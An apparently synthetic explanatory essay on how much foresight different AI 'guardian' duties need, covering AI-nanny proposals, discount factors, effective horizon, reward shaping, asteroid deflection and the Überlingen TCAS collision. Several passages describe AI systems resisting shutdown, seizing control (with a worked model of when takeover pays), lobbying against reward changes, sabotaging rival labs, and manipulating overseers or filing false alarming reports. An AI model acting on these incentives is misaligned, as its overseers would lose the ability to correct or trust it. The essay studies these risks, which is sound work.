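# How much foresight different catastrophe-prevention duties require

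## What duties might an AI guardian have, and why does foresight matter?

An AI guardian is an artificial intelligence system with a standing task of preventing some catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or the release of an AI that turns against people. Writers on AI safety have discussed such systems since at least 2011, mostly as proposals. The guardian duties they describe range from surveillance to shutting down other people's research, and require very different amounts of foresight. Some only require the guardian to examine the item in front of it, while others require it to forecast how several governments will behave over years, including towards the guardian itself.

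Refusing a suspicious order for DNA is a simple duty. If a DNA manufacturer's software flags a sequence because it matches part of a dangerous virus, the guardian refuses the order. To do this, it needs only the sequence, a list of dangerous sequences and a rule about matches. It doesn't need to know who the customer is or predict what they will try next.

Suppose the guardian learns that a rival laboratory has nearly finished an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity intend. Whether the guardian should sabotage the laboratory depends on whether the project would otherwise have worked, how long the damage would delay it, whether the laboratory's government would trace the attack and retaliate, and how every other laboratory would respond to the news. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*,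 point out that if an AI built in the United States prevented the creation of another in China, international law could treat this as an act of war. The duty can also have consequences before the guardian acts, since, they add, a country expecting such an AI might launch a nuclear strike to stop anyone from building it.

### Two designs for a guardian

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) calls such a guardian an "AI Nanny". He argues that nobody can halt technology, that small groups need less and less money and skill to do great damage with it, and that human institutions are losing the ability to keep watch. He wants humanity to reach what he calls a positive Singularity, a burst of technological change, driven by superhuman AI, that turns out well for people. Since nobody knows how to bring that about, he proposes a temporary guardian to keep things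 stable in the meantime.

Goertzel's AI nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots. Its mandates would be to help abolish disease, involuntary death and material scarcity, and to prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. It would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would also be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or taking actions whose results most people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand. In the journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considers a nanny that would delay the Singularity forever.

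Much of this requires foresight. To suppress a threatening technology, the nanny must judge where a line of research will lead, perhaps decades ahead. To respect its inhibition against actions that a majority would oppose, it must predict how billions of people would react to a plan they haven't been told about. Goertzel's nanny chooses whichever actions it "rationally calculates" will best serve its goals.

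Early critics doubted that anyone could make such a machine safe. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems of Friendly AI (AI with dependably benevolent goals), according to an entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. Goertzel thinks the nanny would be much easier to build than Friendly AI, because its makers would forbid the radical self-modification that makes goals hard to preserve. Steve Omohundro has argued that AI systems tend to seek resources and power, but Goertzel thinks this applies to an AI competing with rough equals, and the nanny would have none. However, a mandate to suppress whatever threatens its work already gives the nanny a reason to protect its own position, even without competitors.

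In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin objects that Goertzel's nanny would still be superintelligent and therefore hard to control. He proposes building a guardian with the same aim from narrow AI, which is strong in a limited field and relies more on large amounts of data and other resources than on general problem-solving. Under his plan, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower would first use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival can resist. A global surveillance system, the "AI police", would then watch everyone who might create unauthorised artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work). Turchin calls the plan dangerous but realistic.

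Turchin's guardian is narrow, but it has to look ahead, because his AI police are to predict what terrorists and other offenders will do and stop them in advance. Narrowness limits the range of subjects a system can handle, not how far ahead it looks within that range. A chess program can only play chess, but it plans many moves ahead. Among the narrow systems that might win the decisive advantage, Turchin lists programs that win strategic games and simulations of the world that predict people's behaviour. A guardian built from such parts could plan very well despite being limited to a few subjects.

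### What foresight consists of

"Foresight" covers several abilities, and a duty may need one without the others.

The planning horizon is how far ahead an agent must consider consequences to choose the right action now. Someone planting an orchard has to think about the next thirty years, whereas a week is enough for buying milk. Researchers often express how much an agent values the future as a discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. Only the present step counts when γ = 0, but at γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away keeps more than a third of its value.

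Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would happen if someone took an action they haven't taken, including how other people would respond. For example, a parent who is considering confiscating a teenager's phone reasons this way when they ask whether the teenager would borrow a friend's. The parent may be looking only one evening ahead, but they still have to model how the teenager thinks.

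Consequentialist planning means choosing actions by predicting their outcomes and searching for ones that achieve a goal. For example, a wedding guest plans this way when she checks different combinations of trains until she finds one that gets her there by noon.

A myopic system chooses each output for its immediate score and ignores later consequences. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a test in which pressing a button adds one point now and subtracts ten in the next round. A myopic agent whose only goal is points should press it every time.

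A rule-bound system handles each situation by following a rule written in advance, and does not revise that rule. One example is a shop till that blocks the sale of a third packet of painkillers.

The last two are distinct, though they are easy to confuse because both sound modest and mechanical. A myopic system still searches for the highest score it can get, and myopia does not require it to get that score honestly. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent that seeks its overseer's approval and so has an incentive to alter the overseer's brain chemistry. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on training AI systems to look only one step ahead, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) concede a milder version of the problem, in which such a system may still have reason to persuade a human rater that its action will turn out well when it will not. A myopic DNA screener that earned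 a point for each refusal its supervisor endorsed might learn to write alarming reports about harmless orders, which would require no planning ahead but would break any sensible rule about accuracy.

The till shows the opposite combination. It does not look ahead or model what a customer wants with the tablets. But whoever wrote the rule may have thought hard about overdoses, impulse buying, and how many people would bother to walk to a second shop. The rule writer supplies the foresight, so the executor, the party or system that applies the rule, does not need any. Much of the hope for simple guardians rests on this division of labour. It is more disputed whether a myopic learning system can get foresight in a similar way, from a far-sighted overseer who scores its actions.

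### Why designers want a guardian with little foresight

An agent that values the future has a use for anything that may help it later, including money, computing power, allies and, above all, its own continued operation, since it can achieve nothing more once it is shut down. A far-sighted guardian therefore has some reason to resist correction and gather power. It also has a reason to widen its mandate, since almost anything might one day bear on the catastrophe it guards against. A system that gives no weight to later consequences lacks these reasons, as does a rule-bound system, which does not choose actions for their results. Farquhar and colleagues state the point as a theorem about reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control every later state of its environment, while an agent optimised for one step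 at a time has an incentive to control only the present state and reward.

A simple model shows how an agent's horizon affects whether it gains by seizing control. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models an agent that earns a reward r at every step but has a probability p per step of being shut down by humans. It can remove that risk by seizing control at a one-off cost C. With discount factor γ, cooperating permanently is worth r / (1 − γ(1 − p)), and seizing control at once is worth γr / (1 − γ) − C. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about 50r and seizure 99r − C, so the agent gains by seizing control unless C exceeds about 49 steps' worth of reward. With γ = 0.9, the same formulas give about 9.2r for cooperation and 9r − C for seizure, so the agent loses by seizing control even if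 C is zero. At γ = 0, it would give up its reward for the current step and gain nothing it values.

The model favours the attacker by assuming that a takeover always succeeds, whereas a real agent would have to allow for failure. Saklakov also shows that if an agent's values penalise confrontation heavily enough, it has no incentive to confront anyone, however far ahead it looks. But Goertzel and Turchin want a guardian because they think nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence reliably benevolent. A designer who agrees will not want to depend on values alone, and shortening the agent's horizon offers a second safeguard.

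Outside toy models, the claim that foresight gives an agent a motive to avoid shutdown is better supported than the claim that it leads the agent to seize the world. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Thornley (2024) proves that, under certain conditions on an agent's preferences, the more patient the agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate its own off-switch. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more critical of related work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, on which Saklakov builds. In their models, shutdown is typically a state that leads only back to itself, so most goals favour avoiding it because it rules out every other option. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, without much argument, that agents with γ close to 1 will tend to amass resources at everyone else's expense. Shutdown avoidance alone may be bad enough in a guardian, since its operators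 would lose the means of correcting it.

### What the limit costs

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how law might secure the power to halt AI systems, observes that patience is also part of what makes an agent useful. Farquhar and colleagues accept a similar drawback in their own method, since agents trained to look one step ahead will not learn strategies that humans cannot follow, whether harmful or brilliant. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the loss of performance from technical fixes for shutdown as a high "safety tax", and argues that whether to accept it should depend on how much agents would resist being switched off.

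Limiting foresight makes most software somewhat less effective, but it may leave a guardian unable to deal with some dangers. An opponent who plans several moves ahead can get around a system that doesn't, and any serious decision about sabotage has to consider retaliation. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, because such agents have an incentive to thwart human control and tests are unlikely to reveal it. An AI able to run a campaign against a rival laboratory on its own judgement would very probably fall under that ban. If the paper is right, people will have to keep that duty for themselves, or give the guardian only the parts that need little foresight.

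Which duties, or parts of duties, those are is the question for the sections that follow. Turchin and colleagues do rank possible nannies, on a ladder of four levels. The lowest is a surveillance network without much intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI, and the highest is Goertzel's superintelligence. Their ladder measures intelligence, however, and a dim surveillance network may well face clever opponents. The ordering by foresight here comes from no published scale. It draws together separate literatures, and it covers these duties:

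- responding to a hazard that is visible years ahead, such as an approaching asteroid;
- screening orders for synthetic DNA;
- detecting AI training that breaks a legal limit;
- keeping up such screening and detection once opponents have learned the rule;
- finding a covert bioweapons programme;
- stopping a rival's unaligned AI project.

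## How can the foresight a duty requires be measured?

Researchers who study planning describe a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, the reward for taking each action in each state, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. At each step, the agent acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the best policy earns the most reward over time.

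In an example with invented numbers, a customs guardian must decide whether to block a suspicious shipment at a port or let it through and watch it. Blocking it is worth +1 now and ends the matter. Letting it through and watching it is worth -1 now, because of the extra staff and the risk, but gives a 50% chance that the shipment will lead investigators to the people behind it at the next step, which is worth +10.

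The usual way to total such rewards is the discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and γ the discount factor. Blocking is worth 1 whatever γ is. Watching is worth −1 + γ × (0.5 × 10), or 5γ − 1. At γ = 0 watching is worth −1, so the system blocks. At γ = 0.9 watching is worth 3.5, so the system watches. The two options are worth the same at γ = 0.4, and watching is worth more at every higher value.

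### How patient must the agent be?

With a discount factor of γ, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ). Researchers therefore treat 1/(1 − γ) as a rough planning horizon, which is about 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Later rewards still count, but only slightly. The horizon is measured in steps, so its length in time depends on how often the agent decides. At γ = 0.9, it is about ten weeks for a customs guardian that decides once a week and about ten seconds for a trading program that decides every second.

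The 0.4 in the shipment example is the task's Blackwell discount factor, the value of γ above which extra patience no longer changes what the agent should do. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) proves that every task with finitely many states and actions has one. The value of any policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies can cross only finitely many times between 0 and 1, and their ranking stays fixed above the last crossing. The paper proves the same for some tasks in which the agent knows the probabilities only to within a range, which is closer to a real guardian's position.

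This threshold is a natural measure of the patience a duty requires, but below it, more patience does not always lead to better decisions. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes how the possible discount factors split into finitely many ranges, each with its own best policy. The same policy can be best at low and high discount factors but not in between. Suppose that raiding a warehouse has a value of −1 now, +5 at the next step from arrests, and −5 a step later because the rest of the gang has scattered. Leaving the warehouse alone is worth 0. With discount factor γ, the raid is worth −1 + 5γ − 5γ², which is −1 at γ = 0, +0.25 at γ = 0.5 and −0.55 at γ = 0.9, so of these three guardians only the moderately patient one raids the warehouse. A designer who halves a guardian's horizon as a compromise may therefore get worse decisions than either extreme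 would give.

In the worst case, the threshold is extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians have constructed tasks with n states in which the horizon at the threshold is of the order of 2 to the power n/3. For 60 states, that is around a million steps. Longer horizons also take more computing. Standard methods for solving a known task need a number of rounds that grows in proportion to the horizon, 1/(1 − γ). For some methods that learn an unknown task by trial, the effort grows with the cube of the horizon. Moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 makes the horizon ten times as long, and could make learning take a thousand times as much effort.

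### How many moves must it think through?

Lookahead is a more concrete measure of foresight. An agent with n-step lookahead considers every sequence of n actions, adds up the rewards each would bring, and takes the first action of the best sequence. With one-step lookahead, the agent blocks the shipment because it compares only +1 with −1. With two-step lookahead, it also counts the possible arrests, so it watches the shipment instead. The computation grows quickly with n, because an agent with A actions available at each step must check Aⁿ sequences. In a task that lasts T steps and rewards only one exact sequence of actions, a learner may have to try nearly all Aᵀ sequences.

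Most tasks are easier than that. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) presents a measure of how much lookahead a task needs before a simple greedy choice is right. It is based on a deliberately crude algorithm. From the current state, the algorithm tries every sequence of k actions, then plays at random until the task ends. It repeats this m times for each sequence, averages the total reward, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average. It then repeats the process from the next state.

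The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A m, where k is the number of steps the algorithm looks ahead, A is the number of available actions, and m is the smallest number of random play-outs per action sequence that lets the algorithm find the best policy at least half the time. The logarithm puts the computation needed for repeated trials on the same scale as the computation needed to look deeper. With three actions, a lookahead of one step and 243 random play-outs per action, the effective horizon is 1 + 5 = 6, even though the algorithm systematically examines only one move. A task can therefore have a long effective horizon either because it needs deep search or because random play gives a faint signal that takes many trials to detect.

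To test the measure, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan needed tasks in which they could list every state. Their collection of 155 tasks consisted of 67 Atari games, 55 levels from a set of procedurally generated games and 33 small grid worlds, each between 10 and 200 steps long. They cut some games short to keep the number of states manageable. They then ran two widely used learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps on each task.

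In 104 of the 155 tasks, the greedy choice was already right at k = 1, meaning that the action with the best average result under random play afterwards was also the best action for a perfect player. PPO solved 80 of those 104 tasks, but only 15 of the other 51. Across the tasks that PPO solved, the amount of practice it needed had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount predicted from the effective horizon, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. The two predictions can differ greatly. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case formula allows for about 10²⁵ steps of practice, while the effective horizon is at most 10.2. Both algorithms learned the game in under 1.5 million steps.

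These tasks were deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always had the same result. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added chance by making the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. In more than half of the altered tasks, a greedy choice based on random play still earned at least 95% of the best possible return. A new algorithm that looked at most five steps ahead before relying on random play solved 69 of the altered tasks, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO, so short lookahead was enough for many tasks but not for all those PPO could solve.

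The "greedy" algorithm picks the action with the highest estimated total reward up to the end of the game, whereas a myopic system picks the one with the highest reward now. The algorithm's results therefore don't show that a myopic system could play most of these games. The two choose differently in the shipment example. If the guardian tries each action once and lets events run their course, watching averages 4 (without discounting) and blocking gives 1. The guardian needs to compare only these two actions, but it must count the arrests that come later. A system with γ = 0 ignores those arrests and blocks.

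Delaying rewards does not by itself lengthen a task's effective horizon. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan compare a task that rewards each correct action immediately with one that gives the same rewards at the very end. A method that ignores everything beyond a fixed window needs a far longer window for the delayed version, but the effective horizon stays the same because random play continues to the end and still collects the rewards. A task is demanding by this measure when it requires a long chain of correct choices before any reward arrives.

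For guardian duties, the effective horizon is useful mainly as an idea. Calculating it requires a complete table of a task's states, which nobody has for a port, let alone for world politics. The algorithm also learns from thousands of random trials, and no one can let a guardian handle real weapons shipments at random. If the duty is to prevent something that has never happened, random trials may provide no signal to learn from. The idea still helps distinguish the problem of a long delay from that of a long chain of decisions, since a duty may involve one without the other.

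### Moving foresight from the executor to the rule writer

A rule writer can supply foresight by changing the score the executor receives. The obvious method is to add bonuses for progress, but this often goes wrong. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the bonus on every lap.

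Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. The cyclist then gains when it approaches the goal and loses when it retreats, so a full circle earns it nothing extra. Along any path, the agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on leaving, which leaves only the potential of the starting state. No action can change that, so the best policies are the same with and without the bonuses. Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling the rewards, no other kind of bonus is safe in every task.

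Any potential preserves the best policy, but if the designer sets each state's potential to its true future value, an executor that looks only at the current score will choose correctly every time. A state's true future value is the discounted sum of rewards that a perfect player would collect from there on. The adjusted score for an action is then its immediate reward, plus the discounted future value of the state it leads to, minus the future value of the present state. This score is zero for the best action and negative for every other.

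In the shipment example, suppose the rule writer values the future at γ = 0.9. A shipment under watch has a future value of 5, half of the 10 that the arrests would be worth, which is discounted to 4.5 one step earlier. The starting state is worth 3.5. Watching therefore scores −1 + 4.5 − 3.5 = 0, and blocking scores 1 − 3.5 = −2.5. The system with γ = 0 now watches, although it has no more information about smugglers than before and still gives no weight to the next step. The rule writer looked ahead for it by working out how often watched shipments lead to arrests and what the arrests are worth.

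An agent trained with shaped rewards still tries to work out long-term consequences if its discount factor is unchanged, even when the added rewards already account for them (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021, *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*). In the paper's experiments on simulated robots, a standard algorithm did worse with shaped rewards than with the original ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore also lower the discount factor, multiplying it by a number λ between 0 and 1, and add to the reward a share of each state's estimated future value that grows as λ falls. At λ = 1 the agent solves the original task, and at λ = 0 it is fully myopic and relies on the estimates for everything beyond the present step. This version learned faster than the standard algorithm on most of the robot tasks.

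The drawback appears when the estimates are wrong. A far-sighted learner can tolerate a badly chosen potential because the errors cancel along the path, but they don't cancel for a myopic executor, which acts on one bonus at a time. In the shipment example, watching is better than blocking only if the chance of arrests exceeds about 22%. If a rule writer estimates 50% and the true chance is 30%, the error does no harm because watching is still the better choice. If the true chance is 10%, watching is worth −0.1, and the system loses 1.1 on every shipment compared with blocking. The losses continue until somebody checks the estimate against the record of arrests.

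The order of the estimates matters more than their accuracy. Cheng and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every state's estimate changes nothing. In their example, an agent moves left or right along a row of ten cells. Estimates from a short-sighted player misled the agent, while estimates from a player moving at random guided it well because they ranked the cells in the right order. The random player did this even though it performed worse than the short-sighted one from the starting cell. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan found something similar in the games, where random play was often good enough to tell which action was best.

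Cheng and colleagues also prove that if no estimate is wrong by more than ε, after allowing for a constant shift, a fully myopic agent that makes the best use of its score loses at most ε/(1 − γ)². This bound is 100 times ε at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 times ε at γ = 0.99. It is probably generous, and typical losses will be much smaller. But the bound grows with the rule writer's horizon, as one would expect when a single number has to summarise more of the future.

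A computed future value can also remove a dangerous incentive without making the agent myopic. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) designs an agent whose operators can replace its reward function while it runs. Such an agent normally has a reason to prevent the change, since the new function may give it less reward. Holtman adds a one-off reward equal to the difference between the agent's future value under the old function and under the new one, so that the agent expects the same total either way.

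He simulated the design in a car factory whose agent prefers to build petrol cars until the public decides that it should build electric ones. Without the payment, the agent spent resources on lobbying to delay the decision, and with enough lobbying power it prevented the change. With the payment, it didn't lobby at any of the eight levels of lobbying power he tried. It still planned production over the life of the factory, assuming that its current reward function would never change. The design requires someone, or some part of the system, to calculate the future values exactly.

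### Where the probabilities come from

All of this takes the probabilities as given, such as the 50% chance of arrests in the shipment example. A real guardian or its rule writer would have to estimate them, and how hard that is depends on the kind of question. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal reasoning, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining.

Seeing means using one fact to predict another. Customs records might show that a third of shipments with forged papers contain weapons. A screener can use this figure without knowing why it holds.

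Doing means predicting the result of an action, and past records alone can give the wrong prediction. Suppose half of all watched shipments led to arrests, but officers watched only shipments they had already received a tip about. Watching every suspicious shipment would then lead to arrests far less often. Finding the arrest rate for all suspicious shipments requires either watching a random sample of them in a trial or understanding how officers chose which shipments to watch.

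Imagining means asking how a past case would have turned out if someone had acted differently. If the guardian blocked a shipment and no attack followed, we can't replay the event to see whether there would have been an attack otherwise. The answer depends on a model of what the buyers intended and what else they could have used. The same question arises whenever people ask whether a preventive rule has worked, because the prevented event can't be observed. Counterfactual reasoning covers both doing and imagining.

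Foresight is also harder to measure when other people respond to the guardian. If smugglers stick to fixed habits, the guardian can treat them much like the weather and learn their behaviour from records and trials. Allamigeon and colleagues use a standard result from game theory that makes this precise, which is that a two-player game becomes an ordinary one-player decision process once one player's policy is fixed. But smugglers who discover that the port watches suspicious shipments will start to send decoys, so the guardian's own policy will lower the 50%. Pearl's methods can represent this reaction only if somebody supplies a model of the smugglers, including what they believe about the guardian.

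This also weakens the method of putting future values into the score. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) note that the guarantee proved by Ng and colleagues is for a single agent in a Markov decision process. In the port, the value of a shipment under watch depends on whether the smugglers know it is being watched. If the rule writer calculated that value before the smugglers found out, it is now wrong, and a myopic executor will still act on it.

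### Five steps and five grades

A duty can need very different amounts of foresight at different moments, so it helps to split it into five steps. First, someone sets the rule, which at the port means deciding which shipments count as suspicious and whether to block or watch them. When a shipment arrives, the guardian notices it, judges whether it fits the rule, and responds. From time to time, someone revises the rule in light of what has happened.

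The table gives five grades for the foresight a step needs. The steps and grades are this reference's own, not taken from a published scale.

| Grade | What the step needs | Example at the port |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A fixed test on one item | Refusing any crate whose label lists a banned chemical |
| 1 | A fixed test with memory across items | Flagging a buyer whose orders over 90 days add up to more than 10 kg |
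| 2 | Forecasting a process that does not react to the guardian | Closing the harbour before a storm arrives |
| 3 | Predicting an adaptive opponent | Choosing which crates to open when smugglers study past inspections |
| 4 | Planning a series of interventions among several actors over years | Persuading three countries to license the chemical, when each waits to see what the others do |

A step's grade is the lowest at which some system could do it well, given what the other steps provide. When the port's rule writer puts future values into the score, the executor can choose between blocking and watching at grade 0. Setting those values requires grade 2 if the smugglers have fixed habits and grade 3 if they adapt. Splitting a duty into steps shows where foresight is needed but doesn't reduce how much the duty requires.

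A process is grade 3 rather than grade 2 if it reacts to the guardian, whether or not people are involved. Forecasting Christmas traffic at an airport is grade 2 because the millions of travellers don't change their plans to defeat the forecast. Bacteria that evolve resistance to a drug are harder to classify, but grade 3 fits them better. No bacterium plans anything, yet the population changes in response to the treatment, and a doctor who ignores this will make the same kind of mistake as a customs officer who ignores decoys.

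The grades also don't fully measure how hard a step is. Forecasting a storm is grade 2 but may take a supercomputer, whereas predicting that a shoplifter will avoid the aisle with the camera is grade 3 and takes little effort. A higher grade doesn't always mean a longer horizon either. A climate forecast at grade 2 may cover a century, while anticipating a smuggler's next move may involve only the next shipment. The planning horizon therefore has to be stated separately where it matters. The grades rank other people's reactions above distance in time because a rule writer can often deal permanently with a distant process that doesn't react to the rule, whereas an opponent can adapt and make the answer out of date.

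How often a step recurs also affects whether people can handle it. At a port facing adaptive smugglers, setting and revising the rule are grade 3, while noticing, judging and responding can stay at grade 0 or 1. If the smugglers need a year to find a way around each rule, a committee of people can revise it and leave the daily work to a simple system. If they need only a day, the committee will always be too late, and the port must either accept the losses or let the system revise its own rule.

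## Does a long warning time mean that a duty needs strategic reasoning?

How far ahead a guardian must look is a separate question from whether it must reason about other people's choices. People working on asteroid defence can look a century ahead, yet most of their work involves no opponent. In September 1983, a Soviet officer had minutes to judge a warning of nuclear attack, and he did so mainly by considering how an American commander would plan one.

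### Forecasting an asteroid

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. Astronomers soon realised that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032.

To estimate the probability of an impact, astronomers measure an asteroid's position against the stars on several nights. Each measurement is slightly off, so many orbits fit the data. They sample many of these orbits, favouring the ones that fit best, and calculate the asteroid's future path along each one under the gravity of the Sun and planets. If 100 out of 10,000 sampled orbits lead to an impact, the estimated probability is 1%.

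On the date of the possible impact, the sampled positions form a long, thin streak. Suppose the streak is 400,000 km long, the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along it, and Earth covers 12,700 km of it. The probability of an impact is then about 3%. If new observations halve the streak's length and Earth is still inside it, the probability doubles. Once the streak no longer reaches Earth, the probability falls to almost nothing. The probability therefore often rises before it falls when an asteroid is going to miss.

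The asteroid 2024 YR4 followed this pattern. In late January 2025, its probability of hitting Earth crossed the 1% threshold at which the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues a notification, and by late February it was well below 1%, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026). The probability peaked at about 3% before NASA cut it to 0.004%. A lunar impact remained possible, and NASA (2025) raised its odds from 3.8% to 4.3% after a James Webb Space Telescope observation improved knowledge of the asteroid's 2032 position by nearly 20%. Two more Webb observations in February 2026 ruled out a lunar impact, and NASA (2026) now expects the asteroid to pass the Moon at a distance of 21,200 km.

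Astronomers learned more about the asteroid's path during those fourteen months, but the path itself did not change. Judging an asteroid is therefore grade 2 (forecasting a process that does not react to the guardian), while the 1% notification is grade 0 because it only requires checking one number against a fixed threshold.

### Choosing a push

To move an asteroid, a guardian must also predict the result of its own action. NASA tested deflection on 26 September 2022 by crashing the DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a rock about 150 metres across that orbits a larger asteroid. The impact shortened its orbit of 11 hours 55 minutes by about 33 minutes. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds.

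The collision changed Dimorphos's speed by only about 2.7 millimetres per second. This was several times the change that the spacecraft's momentum alone would have produced, because debris flying off the surface gave the asteroid an extra push. Before DART, engineers had to estimate this effect from models and laboratory experiments. They have now measured it, but only on one asteroid, and a more solid one might throw off less debris.

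A long warning time makes the duty to deflect an asteroid easier, because a small push is enough if it comes early. The push changes the time the asteroid takes to go round the Sun, so the asteroid gets further ahead of or behind its original schedule with every lap. For a roughly circular orbit, the total shift is about three times the change in speed multiplied by the time elapsed. A change of 2.7 millimetres per second produces a shift of about 2,600 km after ten years and 6,400 km, roughly Earth's radius, after 25. With only one year's warning, a 6,400 km shift would need a push 25 times as strong.

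When an asteroid passes close to Earth, Earth's gravity bends its orbit, and a small difference in the distance of the pass makes a large difference to where the asteroid goes next. Astronomers call a small region of space a "keyhole" if an asteroid passing through it would return to hit Earth years later. Some keyholes are only a few hundred metres wide. A push that makes an asteroid narrowly miss Earth in 2032 could send it through a keyhole and cause an impact a decade later.

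A guardian scored only on a miss in 2032 would have no reason to check for this. But the rule writer can require the check in advance by rejecting any push that leaves a significant chance of impact within a hundred years. The calculation is long, but it doesn't involve an opponent trying to defeat the guardian.

### The deflection dilemma

Preventing asteroid impacts involves an opponent once somebody can use the same technology to cause one. *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994) raised this problem. The London Review of Books describes the central paradox, which is that the ability to deflect asteroids could make an impact more likely. Many more asteroids pass near Earth than hit it, so a country with a powerful deflector would have many to choose from as weapons. Sagan compared this to the story of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily whose people drained a marsh to improve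 public health. In Skeptic's retelling, the marsh had also kept out their enemies, who then destroyed the city.

Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* takes the opposite view, and the arithmetic supports it for a push like DART's. Moving an asteroid by 400,000 km, about the distance to the Moon, would take a push about 60 times as strong, even if it were made 25 years ahead. An attacker would also have to aim precisely. Astronomers around the world would see the asteroid approaching, and other countries would have years to push it away again. A state that wanted to destroy a city already has faster weapons. The worry is more serious for nuclear deflection, which could deliver a much stronger push and would put nuclear explosives in space in the name of defence.

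The dilemma therefore concerns who may build and control a deflector, which is a grade 3 question, or grade 4 if several governments must agree over many years. Even without a hostile state, a push too weak to make the asteroid miss Earth would move the point of impact, perhaps from one country to another. Governments would need to settle who accepts that risk before anyone launched. Tracking the asteroid still requires no more strategic reasoning than before.

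### Commands with seconds to spare

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, is a device on airliners that commands pilots to climb or descend when a collision is close. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, works out their distance, height and speed, and recalculates the time left until the closest approach every second. Above 20,000 feet, if the aircraft are going to pass too close, TCAS gives a warning 48 seconds before the closest approach and a command at 35 seconds. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew receives a command to climb and the other to descend.

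TCAS gives the other crew a matching command and relies on them to follow it, rather than predicting what they will decide. Its forecast is short enough that the designers could reduce it to simple arithmetic. The system therefore needs only grade 1, a fixed test with memory of the last few replies.

On 1 July 2002, that reliance failed over Überlingen in southern Germany. A Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with a crew of two were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation agency, BFU, reconstructs the last minute.

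Both crews heard the TCAS warning 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend. He was handling two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled his main telephone lines and the visual conflict alert on his screen. As he finished speaking, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots, which left 36 seconds until the collision.

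The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS command to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the controller, who did not know about the TCAS commands, repeated his instruction to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS command, which was also to descend, and the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

The pilot Albright (2012) thinks it unfair to blame the Russian crew, because American rules gave TCAS priority over controllers while the international rules did not address the question. The BFU investigators found that the international rules did address it, but unclearly. A technical annex warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS command, but the main operating procedures left the choice to the pilot's judgement. The Tupolev's own manual prohibited such manoeuvres, yet described following the controller's instructions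 as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision. Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots obey TCAS whatever a controller tells them.

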